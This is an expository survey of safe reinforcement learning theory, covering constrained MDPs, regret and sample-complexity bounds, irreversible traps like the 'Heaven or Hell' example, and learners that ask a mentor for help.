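# Sample complexity and the cost of conservatism in safe reinforcement learning

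## What is learned, what counts as safe, and how the cost is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by acting in an environment and observing the rewards that follow. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. The learner should collect as much reward as it can while keeping some measure of cost below a threshold. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among the promising applications.

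A learner that does not know how its environment responds has to try actions to find out, and a safety constraint forbids some of those trials. The forbidden trials may be the ones that would have revealed the best permitted behaviour or supplied evidence that it is safe. How much does the constraint slow learning and reduce reward, and does the learner ever recover what it gave up?

### The decision problem

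Theorists usually model the environment as a Markov decision process with S states and A actions. At each step, the learner chooses an action and the environment moves at random to a next state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s does not depend on anything that happened earlier, though some models let it differ from step to step. "Unknown dynamics" means that the learner starts without these probabilities and must estimate them by counting where its actions lead. Many proofs assume that the learner knows the rewards and costs. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, justify this by arguing that rewards are easier to learn than transitions, so having to learn them too would not change the leading term of the sample count.

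An episode lasts H steps, after which the environment resets. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state and step, an action or a probability for each action. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward over one episode. If π* is a reference policy and the learner runs π₁, …, π_K over K episodes, then

Regret(K) = Σ [V(π*) − V(π_k)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Under a constraint, π* is normally the optimal safe policy, the one with the highest value among those that satisfy the constraint. Its value may be lower than that of the best unconstrained policy. The safety requirement causes this gap, so it would remain even for a learner with perfect knowledge. Regret against the optimal safe policy excludes the gap and counts only the value lost because the learner's knowledge is incomplete.

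A robot that moves in four directions over 20 floor tiles has a small task with 20 states and 4 actions. If episodes last 10 steps and reward and cost each lie between 0 and 1 per step, values and expected costs per episode lie between 0 and 10. The learner has 80 state-action pairs to investigate, or 800 state-action-step combinations if the dynamics vary with the step.

### Three kinds of constraint

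The most common constraint limits expected cost. The learner maximises V_r(π), the expected total reward of an episode, subject to V_c(π) ≤ b, where V_c(π) is the expected total cost and b is the limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), written in the notation of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026). The Slater constant ζ is the distance between b and the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve. A small ζ makes it harder to learn under a strict limit. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows some bad episodes. With b = 2 in the 20-state task, a policy that incurs no cost in four episodes out of five and the full 10 in the fifth is exactly on the limit.

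A step-wise constraint removes this averaging over time. In its strictest form, the cost at every step must stay within a threshold with probability one. Wachi and colleagues cite planetary exploration and medical treatment as uses. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the constraint now from the states from which a given policy will keep satisfying it. A robot sliding towards a stairwell is in the first set but not the second. The learner therefore has to certify later steps as well as the next one, which requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

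Wachi and colleagues show that a cap on an episode's total cost, if it must hold with certainty, is equivalent to a limit at each step equal to the remaining budget. They add that constraints that must hold with certainty usually lead to lower reward than constraints on an average.

The remaining kind of constraint concerns reward. Often an operator already has a baseline policy that works tolerably, and would accept a learner only if it never does much worse. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to stay above a floor, with high probability. The margin κ is the baseline's value minus that floor. Earlier work applied the floor to the running total over all episodes, which is a much weaker constraint. Suppose the baseline earns 5 per episode and the floor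 is 4. After 100 episodes of the baseline, the learner's total is 100 units above the floor, so it could run 25 episodes that earn nothing without violating the weaker constraint.

A per-episode floor is a CMDP in which the cost is one minus the reward and the limit is H minus the floor. Unlike in a general CMDP, the unconstrained optimum always satisfies the constraint, because its return is at least as high as the baseline's. The floor therefore restricts which policies the learner may use while learning, but it doesn't reduce the return of the best allowed policy.

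### Safe during learning, or only afterwards

Many results guarantee safety only for the final policy. Wachi and colleagues tabulate representative methods and mark which have a safety guarantee during training and which only after convergence. Among the online methods for expected-cost constraints, only the 2022 algorithm DOPE has a guarantee during training, and most of the others have no formal safety guarantee, even after convergence. By contrast, seven of the eight methods for step-wise constraints with a fixed threshold have a safety guarantee during training, but only one of the eight, SNO-MDP, also guarantees near-optimal reward.

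That table is a selection from early 2024, so absence from it proves little. For example, it omits OptPess-LP, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) designed in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* to keep every training episode within an expected-cost limit. Still, it is suggestive that researchers could prove that the step-wise learners in the table stay safe but, with one exception, could not prove that they end up performing well.

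"Safe during training" has several meanings. OptPess-LP guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies the learner runs have an expected cost within the limit b. A looser measure sums V_c(π_k) − b over the episodes and counts the total only if it is positive, so an episode below the limit can offset one above it. If b = 2, episodes with expected costs of 4 and 0 give a total violation of 0. Some authors therefore sum only the positive excesses, which gives 2 in the same example.

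### What caution can cost

Conservatism can slow learning. Sample complexity is the number of episodes or transitions a learner needs before, with probability at least 1 − δ, it has a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. A constrained learner may need more samples than an unconstrained one because it has to collect them safely, or because the guarantee has to cover the constraints as well as the return.

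Regret measures a different quantity, the reward lost while learning. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, considers regret the natural measure when occasional mistakes are tolerable and the interaction is long, and a PAC guarantee the right one when someone must decide whether a policy is fit to deploy.

The worst outcome is a permanent loss of reward because the learner never certifies the best safe policy. Regret then grows linearly. If the best policy a learner can ever certify earns 0.5 less per episode than the optimal safe policy, the learner's regret grows by at least 0.5 every episode. Ordinary learning regret grows like √K over K episodes, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. A proof of √K regret against the optimal safe policy therefore rules out a permanent loss. If regret is instead measured against the best policy in the region the learner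 happened to certify, it can be small even when the learner permanently earns less than the optimal safe policy would.

### Simulators, confidence intervals and the two biases

Some of the proofs assume a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Querying a dangerous state in the simulator harms nobody, so safety concerns only the policy the learner delivers. An online learner has to reach each state by acting in the environment, where its actions can cause harm. A sample bound for a generative model therefore gives no information about safety during online learning.

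With either source of data, the learner works from estimates. Each estimate has a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with high probability. OptPess-LP sets the radius of this interval to β = √(Z/N), so quadrupling N halves the radius. Here N is the number of earlier visits to the given state and action at the given step, and Z = log(16S²AHK/δ).

Optimism means judging an uncertain quantity by the favourable end of its interval. Optimism about reward makes unfamiliar actions look attractive, so the learner tries them, and either they turn out well or the interval shrinks. Pessimism uses the unfavourable end, and pessimism about cost restricts the learner to policies whose highest plausible cost is within the limit.

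The pessimistic bias can be very large. OptPess-LP adds (1 + HS)β to each estimated cost, where the HS part covers errors about which state comes next and what that state will lead to. In the 20-state task, the multiplier (1 + HS) is 201. Over 80,000 episodes with δ = 0.05, Z is about 27, and after 100 visits β is about 0.5. The algorithm then assigns a pessimistic cost of more than 100 to a step whose true cost is at most 1. The added amount would fall to 0.1 only after more than 100 million visits. Li and colleagues use tighter intervals that depend on the variance of the estimated values, and part of the progress in this field has come from tightening intervals in this way.

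Pessimism can also perpetuate itself. If the pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost is too high, the learner does not run the policy, gathers no data on the actions that only it takes, and so never improves the estimate. This is one way a learner can permanently lose reward. When the learner can escape this loop, it usually does so by starting from something known in advance, such as a baseline policy that is already safe.

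### Drawing a policy at random

Suppose the learner draws one of two policies at the start of an episode, π₂ with probability w and π₁ otherwise, and follows it to the end. Expected reward and expected cost are then linear in the weights:

V(mixture) = (1 − w) V(π₁) + w V(π₂).

Suppose the cost limit is 2, a safe baseline has expected cost 1, and a promising policy has an expected cost that might be as high as 5. If the learner runs the promising policy with probability w = 1/4 in each episode and the baseline otherwise, its expected cost is at most 2. It can collect data on the promising policy this way and raise w if the upper bound on that policy's expected cost falls. EpsMix, one of the two algorithms by Li and colleagues, applies the same idea to a lower limit on reward.

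As Li and colleagues acknowledge for EpsMix, the constraint holds only on average over the draw. If the draw selects the doubtful policy, the episode that follows may well violate the limit. A step-wise constraint that must hold with probability one rules out this approach, because any positive chance of a forbidden step violates it.

The linearity also depends on drawing the policy once per episode. Suppose an episode has two steps and gives a reward of 1 only if action *a* is chosen at both. One policy always chooses *a*, and the other never does. Drawing one of them with equal probability at the start gives an average reward of 0.5, but drawing again at each step gives 0.25. StepMix, the other algorithm by Li and colleagues, randomises within the episode, but the linear rule still holds because the policies it mixes differ at only one step.

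An unconstrained problem always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Vaswani and colleagues point out that a constrained optimum may require random choices. If the baseline above earns 2, and the other policy earns 8 at a cost of exactly 5, the quarter mixture earns 3.5 and exactly meets the cost limit. The baseline alone would earn less, and the other policy alone would break the constraint.

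### The price of learning without a constraint

To see what a constraint adds, one needs the cost of learning without it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, established this for finite problems whose dynamics may differ from step to step. Their algorithm is optimistic about reward and has regret of order

min{√(H³SAK), HK}

for any number of episodes K. This matches a known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. HK is the trivial ceiling, as nobody can lose more than H per episode. Earlier algorithms reached the same rate only after a long run-in, which for the 20-state task works out at about 32 million episodes for the 2017 algorithm UCBVI and 320,000 for the best of its successors. Steier still gives the corresponding sample complexity as the benchmark: about SAH³/ε² episodes, or SAH⁴/ε² transitions. Even a generative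 model would not improve on this order.

A regret bound gives a sample complexity bound if the learner outputs a mixture, meaning one of its K past policies drawn at random. The mixture's expected shortfall is the average regret, √(H³SA/K), which falls to ε at K = SAH³/ε². Its expected cost is likewise the average cost over the training episodes, so if the learner stayed within an expected-cost limit on average, the mixture satisfies that limit.

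For the 20-state task, SAH³ is 80,000. Learning a policy whose expected reward is within 1 of the optimum, or a tenth of the largest possible reward, takes on the order of 80,000 episodes. Getting within 0.1 takes on the order of 8 million. Regret over the first 80,000 episodes is on the order of 80,000, an average of about 1 per episode.

These numbers are more useful for ratios than as forecasts. The full regret bound has the fifth power of log(SAHK/δ) under the square root. At 80,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, that factor alone multiplies the figure by about 2,000, which puts it far above the trivial ceiling of 800,000. Zhang and colleagues also remark that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees. The rates do reliably show how difficulty scales, and whether a constraint multiplies the unconstrained bound or only adds to it.

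Conventions also differ between papers. Lower regret is possible when the dynamics are the same at every step. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that its algorithm, which is near-optimal for step-dependent dynamics, may then have regret √H times the optimum, a factor of about 3 in the 20-state task. Other papers have no fixed episode length and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. Vaswani and colleagues' unconstrained rate for that setting, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), counts single transitions, so its third power is not directly comparable with the H³ above. Some papers also rescale all values to lie between 0 and 1, so the same ε stands for an error 1/(1 − γ) times as large on the original scale.

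## Impossibility proofs, and what help from a mentor changes

The √K regret bound for unconstrained learning depends on the environment resetting after every episode, which limits the loss from any one mistake to H. Many of the accidents that motivate safety constraints are not followed by a reset. For example, a robot that falls down a stairwell does not start again at the top. A short proof shows that without resets, or some other assumption in their place, no learner can guarantee low regret, however cautious it is.

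### Two untried actions

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the standard example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two actions, left and right, and has tried neither. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, a state that gives 0. The learner can never leave either state, and it gets a single run of T steps. In world A left leads to Heaven, and in world B right does. The learner can't observe any difference between the two worlds before it chooses.

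Suppose the learner goes left with probability p. Its expected regret is (1 − p)T in world A and pT in world B. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and no learner can guarantee less than T/2. A coin flip gives exactly T/2 in both worlds. A longer run doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to T.

A safe third action looks as if it should help. Let "stay" pay 0.5 and leave the learner where it is, and suppose the learner stays for N steps before it picks a direction. Each of those steps costs it 0.5, because it could have been in Heaven. The direction it then picks is wrong in one of the two worlds, so its loss, averaged over the two, is half of the remaining T − N steps. The total is

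N/2 + (T − N)/2 = T/2,

whatever N is. A learner that never moves loses T/2 for certain, and one that moves at once loses either T or nothing. Staying gives no information, since it looks the same in both worlds. If it paid 0.9, a learner that never moved would lose only T/10, but that loss would still be linear in T.

Now suppose that Hell also violates a step-wise constraint that must hold with probability one. The learner then has to stay forever. It loses T/2 in both worlds, although each world contains a safe action that gives twice the reward of staying. This is the simplest form of the permanent loss of reward described in the previous section, and no algorithm that satisfies the constraint can avoid it.

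*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had earlier used almost the same pair of worlds. In one world, the first action keeps the learner in a state that gives a reward of 1, and the second sends it permanently to a state that gives a reward of 0. In the other world, the actions' effects are swapped. Kosoy calls the zero-reward state a trap, meaning a state that causes linear regret for any learner that enters it. Algorithms with sublinear regret guarantees for broad classes of environments usually try actions at random for a while, so, as Kosoy points out, they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

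### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The proof shows that every learner does badly in some world, but that world can differ from one learner to another. A learner that always goes left, for example, has no regret in world A. The argument is strong only when the learner has no reason to think one world more likely than the other. If evidence from before the run makes world A 99% likely, always going left has an expected regret of T/100. That is still linear in T, but whether it is acceptable depends on what Hell stands for.

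Ordinary tasks usually provide this kind of evidence. A robot's camera can see the edge of a table, and objects near the edge tend to fall. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed a learner that learns to recognise irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and requests human intervention only when needed. "Irreversible" here means that the learner cannot undo the accident alone. A person can pick the object up again, so the learner can have a few accidents and learn from them, which is impossible in Heaven or Hell.

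A worst-case proof therefore gives no estimate of how often indistinguishable traps occur in kitchens or warehouses, or of how much a sensible learner would lose there. It is useful for reading other results, because any paper with a regret guarantee must make an assumption that rules out Heaven or Hell, and that assumption is worth finding.

### What each escape assumes

The most common assumption is that the learner can recover from any error, either because the environment resets or because the learner can get from any state to any other. With a reset every 10 steps, Heaven or Hell becomes trivial. The learner goes left in the first episode, loses at most 10 units of reward, and can choose the correct direction from then on.

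A less obvious version changes the definition of regret. Some papers compare the learner with the reference policy on the states the learner visits. Plaut and colleagues note that a learner in Hell counts as successful under this definition, because all actions there are equally bad. Such a regret bound can be correct for a run without resets and still give no protection against traps.

Other papers assume prior knowledge. A learner that knows exactly which actions break the constraint has nothing left to discover about safety. More often, the learner knows one safe policy. That alone isn't enough, because "stay" was also a safe policy and didn't help. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, identify two further assumptions in these proofs, an upper bound on the violation at any one step and a known margin κ by which the safe policy satisfies the constraint. Together, these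 assumptions allow the use of the mixtures described earlier. The resulting bounds typically worsen in proportion to 1/κ. Plaut and colleagues add that OptPess-LP and a similar method from 2024 also rely on resets.

Liaw and Plaut themselves assume smoothness. At each step, their learner sees an input x, a point in n-dimensional space. It can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. They assume that the reward for committing is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The learner can therefore bound its loss before committing. With L = 1, it would lose less than 0.1 by committing at distance 0.1 from the origin, but might lose nearly 100 at distance 100. Their algorithm commits only inside a trusted region around the origin, and only where it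 cannot already infer from its data that committing is harmful. The region is larger for longer runs. If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret is sublinear, but the bound worsens exponentially with n.

They also prove that some such caution is necessary. If the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, as it can be for a heavy-tailed distribution, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret. Standard bandit algorithms always commit at the first step, because they begin by trying every action once.

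Smoothness no longer helps when every input is unfamiliar, as a version of Heaven or Hell with an option to abstain shows. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin. In one world committing always gives a reward of 1, and in another it gives 1 − LT at these inputs. Both worlds fit everything the learner knows. A single commitment adds LT − 1 to regret in the bad world, and never committing leads to a regret of T in the good one, so regret in the worse of the two worlds is again linear in T.

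### A constraint that hampers even an oracle

Heaven or Hell is hard only because the learner doesn't know the world, and an oracle that did would go straight to Heaven. *SaVeR* (Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak, 2024) shows that in policy evaluation a constraint can do damage even when the learner knows the transition probabilities. The learner must estimate a target policy's value as accurately as it can from n samples, and it may choose which policies to run to collect them. It doesn't know the rewards or the constraint values.

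Mukherjee and colleagues study a setting in which higher constraint values are better. At every point in the data collection, the expected total of these values so far must be at least 1 − α times what a safe baseline policy would have earned. Without this constraint, a learner that samples wisely can bring its mean squared error to within about n^(−3/2) of the error of an oracle that knows the variances in advance. They prove that in some problems, no learner that obeys the constraint can get that close to the unconstrained oracle's error, even if it also knows the variances.

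The example has one state and three actions. The baseline action has a mean constraint value of 0.5 and the second action 0.5 + α, and both have a reward variance of 0.001. The third action is unsafe, with a constraint value of 0, and its reward variance is 0.25, so accurate estimates require many samples of it.

Suppose the target policy chooses each action a third of the time. Without the constraint, the learner should sample actions in proportion to their standard deviations, taking the noisy action about 89% of the time. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires an average of at least 0.45. Even if the learner compensates with the second action, which gives 0.6, it can take the noisy action at most 25% of the time. Its mean squared error is then more than three times the unconstrained oracle's, for any n.

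Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use "intractable" in a limited sense for such problems. The error still falls to zero at the rate 1/n, and the safe learner needs roughly three times as much data for the same accuracy, which is far milder than a loss of T/2. For their positive results, they exclude these cases by a condition on the sample budget and the problem. They also compare their algorithm, SaVeR, with the safe oracle instead of the unconstrained one, and they recover the n^(−3/2) rate in that comparison. Comparing with the safe oracle leaves out the loss caused by the constraint itself, just as regret against the optimal safe policy does.

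### A mentor who is always safe and sometimes right

A learner can solve Heaven or Hell without loss by asking one question of a mentor who knows the way and seeing which direction the mentor takes. Getting this benefit is harder when the mentor is imperfect and the learner should not ask all the time.

In Kosoy's setting the learner has one unbroken run. With a discount factor γ, the run has an effective length of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At each step the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the learner sees both the action and the next state. The mentor must satisfy two conditions:

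- It never takes an action that destroys long-run value, so it never walks into a trap.
- In every state, it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than some ε.

Such a mentor can perform quite poorly. In a problem with one state there are no traps, so a mentor who picks actions at random qualifies if ε is small enough. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would be safe but would never approach the optimum, so a learner has to learn from the mentor and then do better.

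The learner begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, each specifying how the environment responds and how the mentor behaves. It divides the run into blocks. At the start of each block, it draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and adopts the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would never take that action in the current state under at least one of the hypotheses it has not yet discarded. If so, it delegates to the mentor. Otherwise it acts. The mentor takes only safe actions, so an action the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe whichever of them is true.

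Delegation also gives the learner evidence, because hypotheses that disagree about the mentor predict different mentor actions. The learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. It may discard the true one, and the regret bound includes a term for that risk.

Kosoy proves that regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and that the number of delegations is, with high probability, of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this gives about 32,000 units of regret and 32 delegations for an effective run of a million steps. Regret is measured against the true optimum, so the learner ends up close to the best possible behaviour even if its mentor is far from it.

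However, both bounds contain a factor of N^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten hypotheses. Multiplying 32,000 by 32 gives about a million, which is all the reward available in a million-step run. Even with only ten hypotheses, then, the regret bound is vacuous until the run is longer than a million steps, and that assumes every other factor equals 1. The algorithm also needs to know the discount rate in advance. The proof establishes that a little help can in principle overcome traps when the learner has already narrowed the possible worlds down to a short list.

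### How rarely a learner can ask

A learner in an open environment has no short list and may never see exactly the same situation twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study how often such a learner has to ask a mentor for help. At each step the learner sees an input and either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. The learner never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

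The usual goal, an average regret that shrinks to zero, is too weak in this setting. An average risk of one in a thousand per step makes catastrophe practically certain over a million steps. Instead, the total extra risk over a run has to go to zero as runs get longer.

To learn anything about inputs it has not asked about, the learner needs some link between one input and another. The assumption Plaut, Zhu and Russell introduce is called local generalization. If the mentor's action for input x′ is applied to a different input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between them:

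|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here μ is the payoff and π_m is the mentor's policy. The paper's example is a doctor reading X-rays. If a 3 mm spot needs no treatment, then a spot of 3.1 mm with the same density and position probably needs none either. With L = 0.1 per millimetre, using the advice about the smaller spot for the larger one would add at most one percentage point to the risk.

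Even with this assumption, any learner whose queries become rare as runs get longer is, in the worst case, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the interval of inputs from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and vanishes at its edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so a query in one section doesn't help the learner in any other.

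There must be far more sections than queries, so that the learner has to guess in most sections, and far fewer sections than steps, so that its wrong guesses add up to a large risk. With a million steps, 1,000 queries, L = 1 and about 32,000 sections, the learner has asked about at most 3% of the sections and guesses in the rest. It guesses wrong on nearly half a million steps, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. Its chance of surviving the run is about 2%, and falls further if T grows and the number of sections grows more slowly. With a million sections, each wrong guess would add so little risk that the learner would survive with a probability of about 88%.

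Doctors and drivers do not typically behave like a mentor whose correct action flips at random 32,000 times along a single scale. But the construction shows that mentors whose behaviour is too irregular to learn have to be excluded. One standard measure of irregularity is the VC dimension of a class of policies. For two actions, it is the size of the largest set of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. Policies of the form "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than θ" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy can order a biopsy for a smaller spot but not for a larger one. In the construction above, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

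Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose total regret and query rate both go to zero if the class has a finite VC dimension and no small region of inputs receives too much of the probability. The same holds for inputs chosen by an adversary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the threshold policies in the biopsy example. A learner can succeed under these same conditions in ordinary online learning, where no mistake is fatal. So if the learner has a mentor and local generalization, the risk of catastrophe does not make any of the problems covered by these conditions unlearnable.

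Both ingredients are needed in general. Without local generalization, the payoff could be 1 for the mentor's exact action and 0 for any other. A single error would then be fatal, and a learner that rarely queries the mentor cannot reliably avoid making one, even when the VC dimension is finite.

### Three reductions to learning without resets

Avoiding catastrophe is different from earning reward, and in this model the learner's actions need not affect what it sees next. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, some of which may be impossible to leave. The learner has a single run of T steps and no resets. Regret compares the learner with the mentor when both start from the same initial state and each faces the consequences of its own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, the regret is T − 1.

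The proof chains three reductions, each turning a solution of an easier problem into a solution of a harder one. It is easiest to follow with numbers, so suppose T is a million and a single number describes each state (n = 1). We ignore L, logarithms and other constants.

The starting point is an ordinary algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and receives the correct action after every step. If its policy class contains the mentor's policy and has VC dimension d, it makes about d log T mistakes over T steps. In the first reduction, the learner asks the mentor with probability k/T at each step and updates only on the answers it gets, which multiplies the number of mistakes by T/k. For n = 1, Plaut and colleagues set k = T^(3/4). When T is one million, k is about 32,000, so the learner asks on roughly one step in 32 and makes on the order of 32 mistakes.

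The second reduction limits the damage from each mistake. Before following its prediction, the learner checks whether the mentor took the same action in some previously queried state within a distance ε. If so, the learner takes that action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. By local generalization, a mistake that passes this check adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. With ε = T^(−1/2), or 0.001, the 32 mistakes together add a risk of about 0.03. The check requires extra queries, on the order of 1/ε, or 1,000, when the states lie in a range of length 1.

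The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues show that any algorithm with total regret R in the catastrophe problem has regret of at most (T + 1)R in the decision process. They split the learner's shortfall into the part due to being in worse states than the mentor and the part due to taking worse actions in those states. Local generalization, applied here to the transition probabilities, keeps the learner's distribution over states close to the mentor's. In the worst case, a departure loses all the remaining reward, which gives the factor of T. A risk of 0.03 multiplied by a million steps gives a regret bound of about 32,000.

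For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of queries are of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

with logarithms and other factors left out. Both are sublinear for every n, so the learner's average loss goes to zero and it gradually stops needing help. To the authors' knowledge this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states with irreversible transitions. They found only two earlier regret guarantees for learners with outside help in such environments, Kosoy's and one by Maillard and colleagues from 2019, and both assume a finite number of states.

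The exponent makes the guarantee weak in all but the smallest problems. Without the factor of log T, the regret bound for a million steps is about 32,000 at n = 1 and about 530,000 at n = 10, which is more than half of the total reward available. Including that factor, which is about 14, raises the bound for n = 10 well above the total reward, so it guarantees nothing. The average loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 steps at n = 1 and 10²² steps at n = 10. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good encoding might need far fewer.

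This exponent seems to come from covering an n-dimensional space with examples, which takes about 1/εⁿ of them, and probably not from irreversibility. Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which the learner can always recover, under a similar smoothness assumption. Both results are upper bounds, so a better algorithm may exist in either case. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data would improve their bounds considerably, because their learner starts with none and learns only from queries.

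They do not consider the algorithm ready for use. It needs to measure exactly how far each new state is from earlier ones, which would take a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. It must also be given a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and one part of the algorithm requires a very large amount of computation.

The other limitation is that regret is measured against the mentor, who may be suboptimal, so a learner with no regret can still earn less than the optimal safe policy forever. Likewise, the learner becomes about as safe as its mentor and no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. Kosoy's learner outperforms a mediocre mentor, but only if the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and, in every state, the mentor sometimes takes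 the optimal action. Neither proof covers a learner that starts without such a list, faces irreversible errors in an infinite state space, and still reaches the optimal safe policy.

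## Sample-complexity bounds for the policy delivered after training

A learner with a simulator can solve Heaven or Hell safely by querying both actions and seeing where they lead before it delivers a policy. The constraint applies only to the delivered policy, but it can still make learning much slower. The slowdown depends mainly on whether that policy may exceed the cost limit by a small amount.

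### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues compare two targets for a learner with a generative model. Both require the delivered policy's expected reward to be within ε of the optimal safe policy's. Relaxed feasibility allows an expected cost of up to b + ε, while strict feasibility allows at most b. For a discounted problem with one constraint, and ignoring logarithms, they prove that the learner needs about

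- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) samples for strict feasibility.

The relaxed rate equals the rate for learning without a constraint. The strict rate is higher by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where ζ is the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. A proven lower bound matches the strict rate, so no algorithm can guarantee a better one.

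Before 2022, the best bounds for constrained problems were worse than the unconstrained rate in both cases, and nobody knew whether the problems were harder or the proofs were weak. For relaxed feasibility, the proofs were weak. One earlier bound had S² in place of S, and another had the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ) in place of the third. For strict feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues calculate that a 2021 bound by Bai and colleagues has the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) on the usual scale. The published version has only the second power, which looks better than the rate above, because Bai and colleagues rescaled all values to lie between 0 and 1.

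### Putting a price on cost

The same algorithm achieves both rates. It turns the constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones by charging the learner for cost:

1. For every state and action, it draws N next states from the simulator and uses their frequencies as an estimated model.
2. It adds a small random amount to each reward.
3. It replaces the limit b with a slightly higher one for relaxed feasibility, or a slightly lower one for strict feasibility.
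4. It sets a price λ per unit of cost, starting at zero, and finds the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost in the estimated model. If that policy's estimated cost is above the new limit, it raises λ, and if the cost is below the limit, it lowers λ. It rounds λ to the nearest point on a fixed grid and repeats this step T times.
5. It delivers a mixture that draws one of the T policies at random, each with equal probability.

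In the earlier example, the first policy has reward 2 and cost 1, the second has reward 8 and cost 5, and the cost limit is 2. The second policy scores higher when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1.5, and the first scores higher when it is above 1.5. The multiplier therefore rises to about 1.5 and then oscillates around it. It rises in proportion to the excess of 3 each time the algorithm picks the second policy, and falls in proportion to the slack of 1 each time it picks the first. These changes balance when the algorithm picks the second policy a quarter of the time, which is the optimal mixture.

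The random amounts in step 2 and the grid in step 4 are there for the proof. The algorithm chooses its policies with the same data it uses to evaluate them, so a confidence interval for a policy fixed in advance does not apply. The grid limits the number of Lagrange multipliers, and so the number of unconstrained problems the proof has to cover. The random amounts break ties, so each of these problems has a clear best action in every state and small changes in the estimates don't alter its solution. Without the grid and the random amounts, the learner would have to estimate all S²A transition probabilities accurately, which would bring back the extra factor of S.

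The repetitions take computing time but no further samples. The number of repetitions is of order 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for relaxed feasibility and 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) for strict feasibility. Ignoring constants, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, relaxed feasibility requires 160,000 repetitions. Strict feasibility requires 4 million at ζ = 1 and 40 billion at ζ = 0.1.

### Why certainty about the limit is expensive

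The extra factor in the strict rate is easiest to explain with episodes of H steps. If the learner can estimate any policy's expected cost to within Δ, a policy with an estimated cost of b may have a true cost as high as b + Δ. Relaxed feasibility allows this if Δ is at most ε, but strict feasibility requires the learner to aim for a lower limit, b − Δ.

To see how much reward this loses, mix two policies. The optimal safe policy π* has an expected cost of at most b, and the lowest-cost policy π_c has an expected cost of b − ζ. If the learner draws π_c with probability w and π* otherwise, its expected cost is at most

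(1 − w)b + w(b − ζ) = b − wζ.

Setting w = Δ/ζ brings this down to b − Δ. Rewards lie between 0 and H, so the mixture earns at most HΔ/ζ less than π*. The best policy under the lower limit does at least as well as the mixture. To keep the loss below ε, the learner needs a Δ of about εζ/H, so the cost estimates must be H/ζ times as accurate as the reward estimates.

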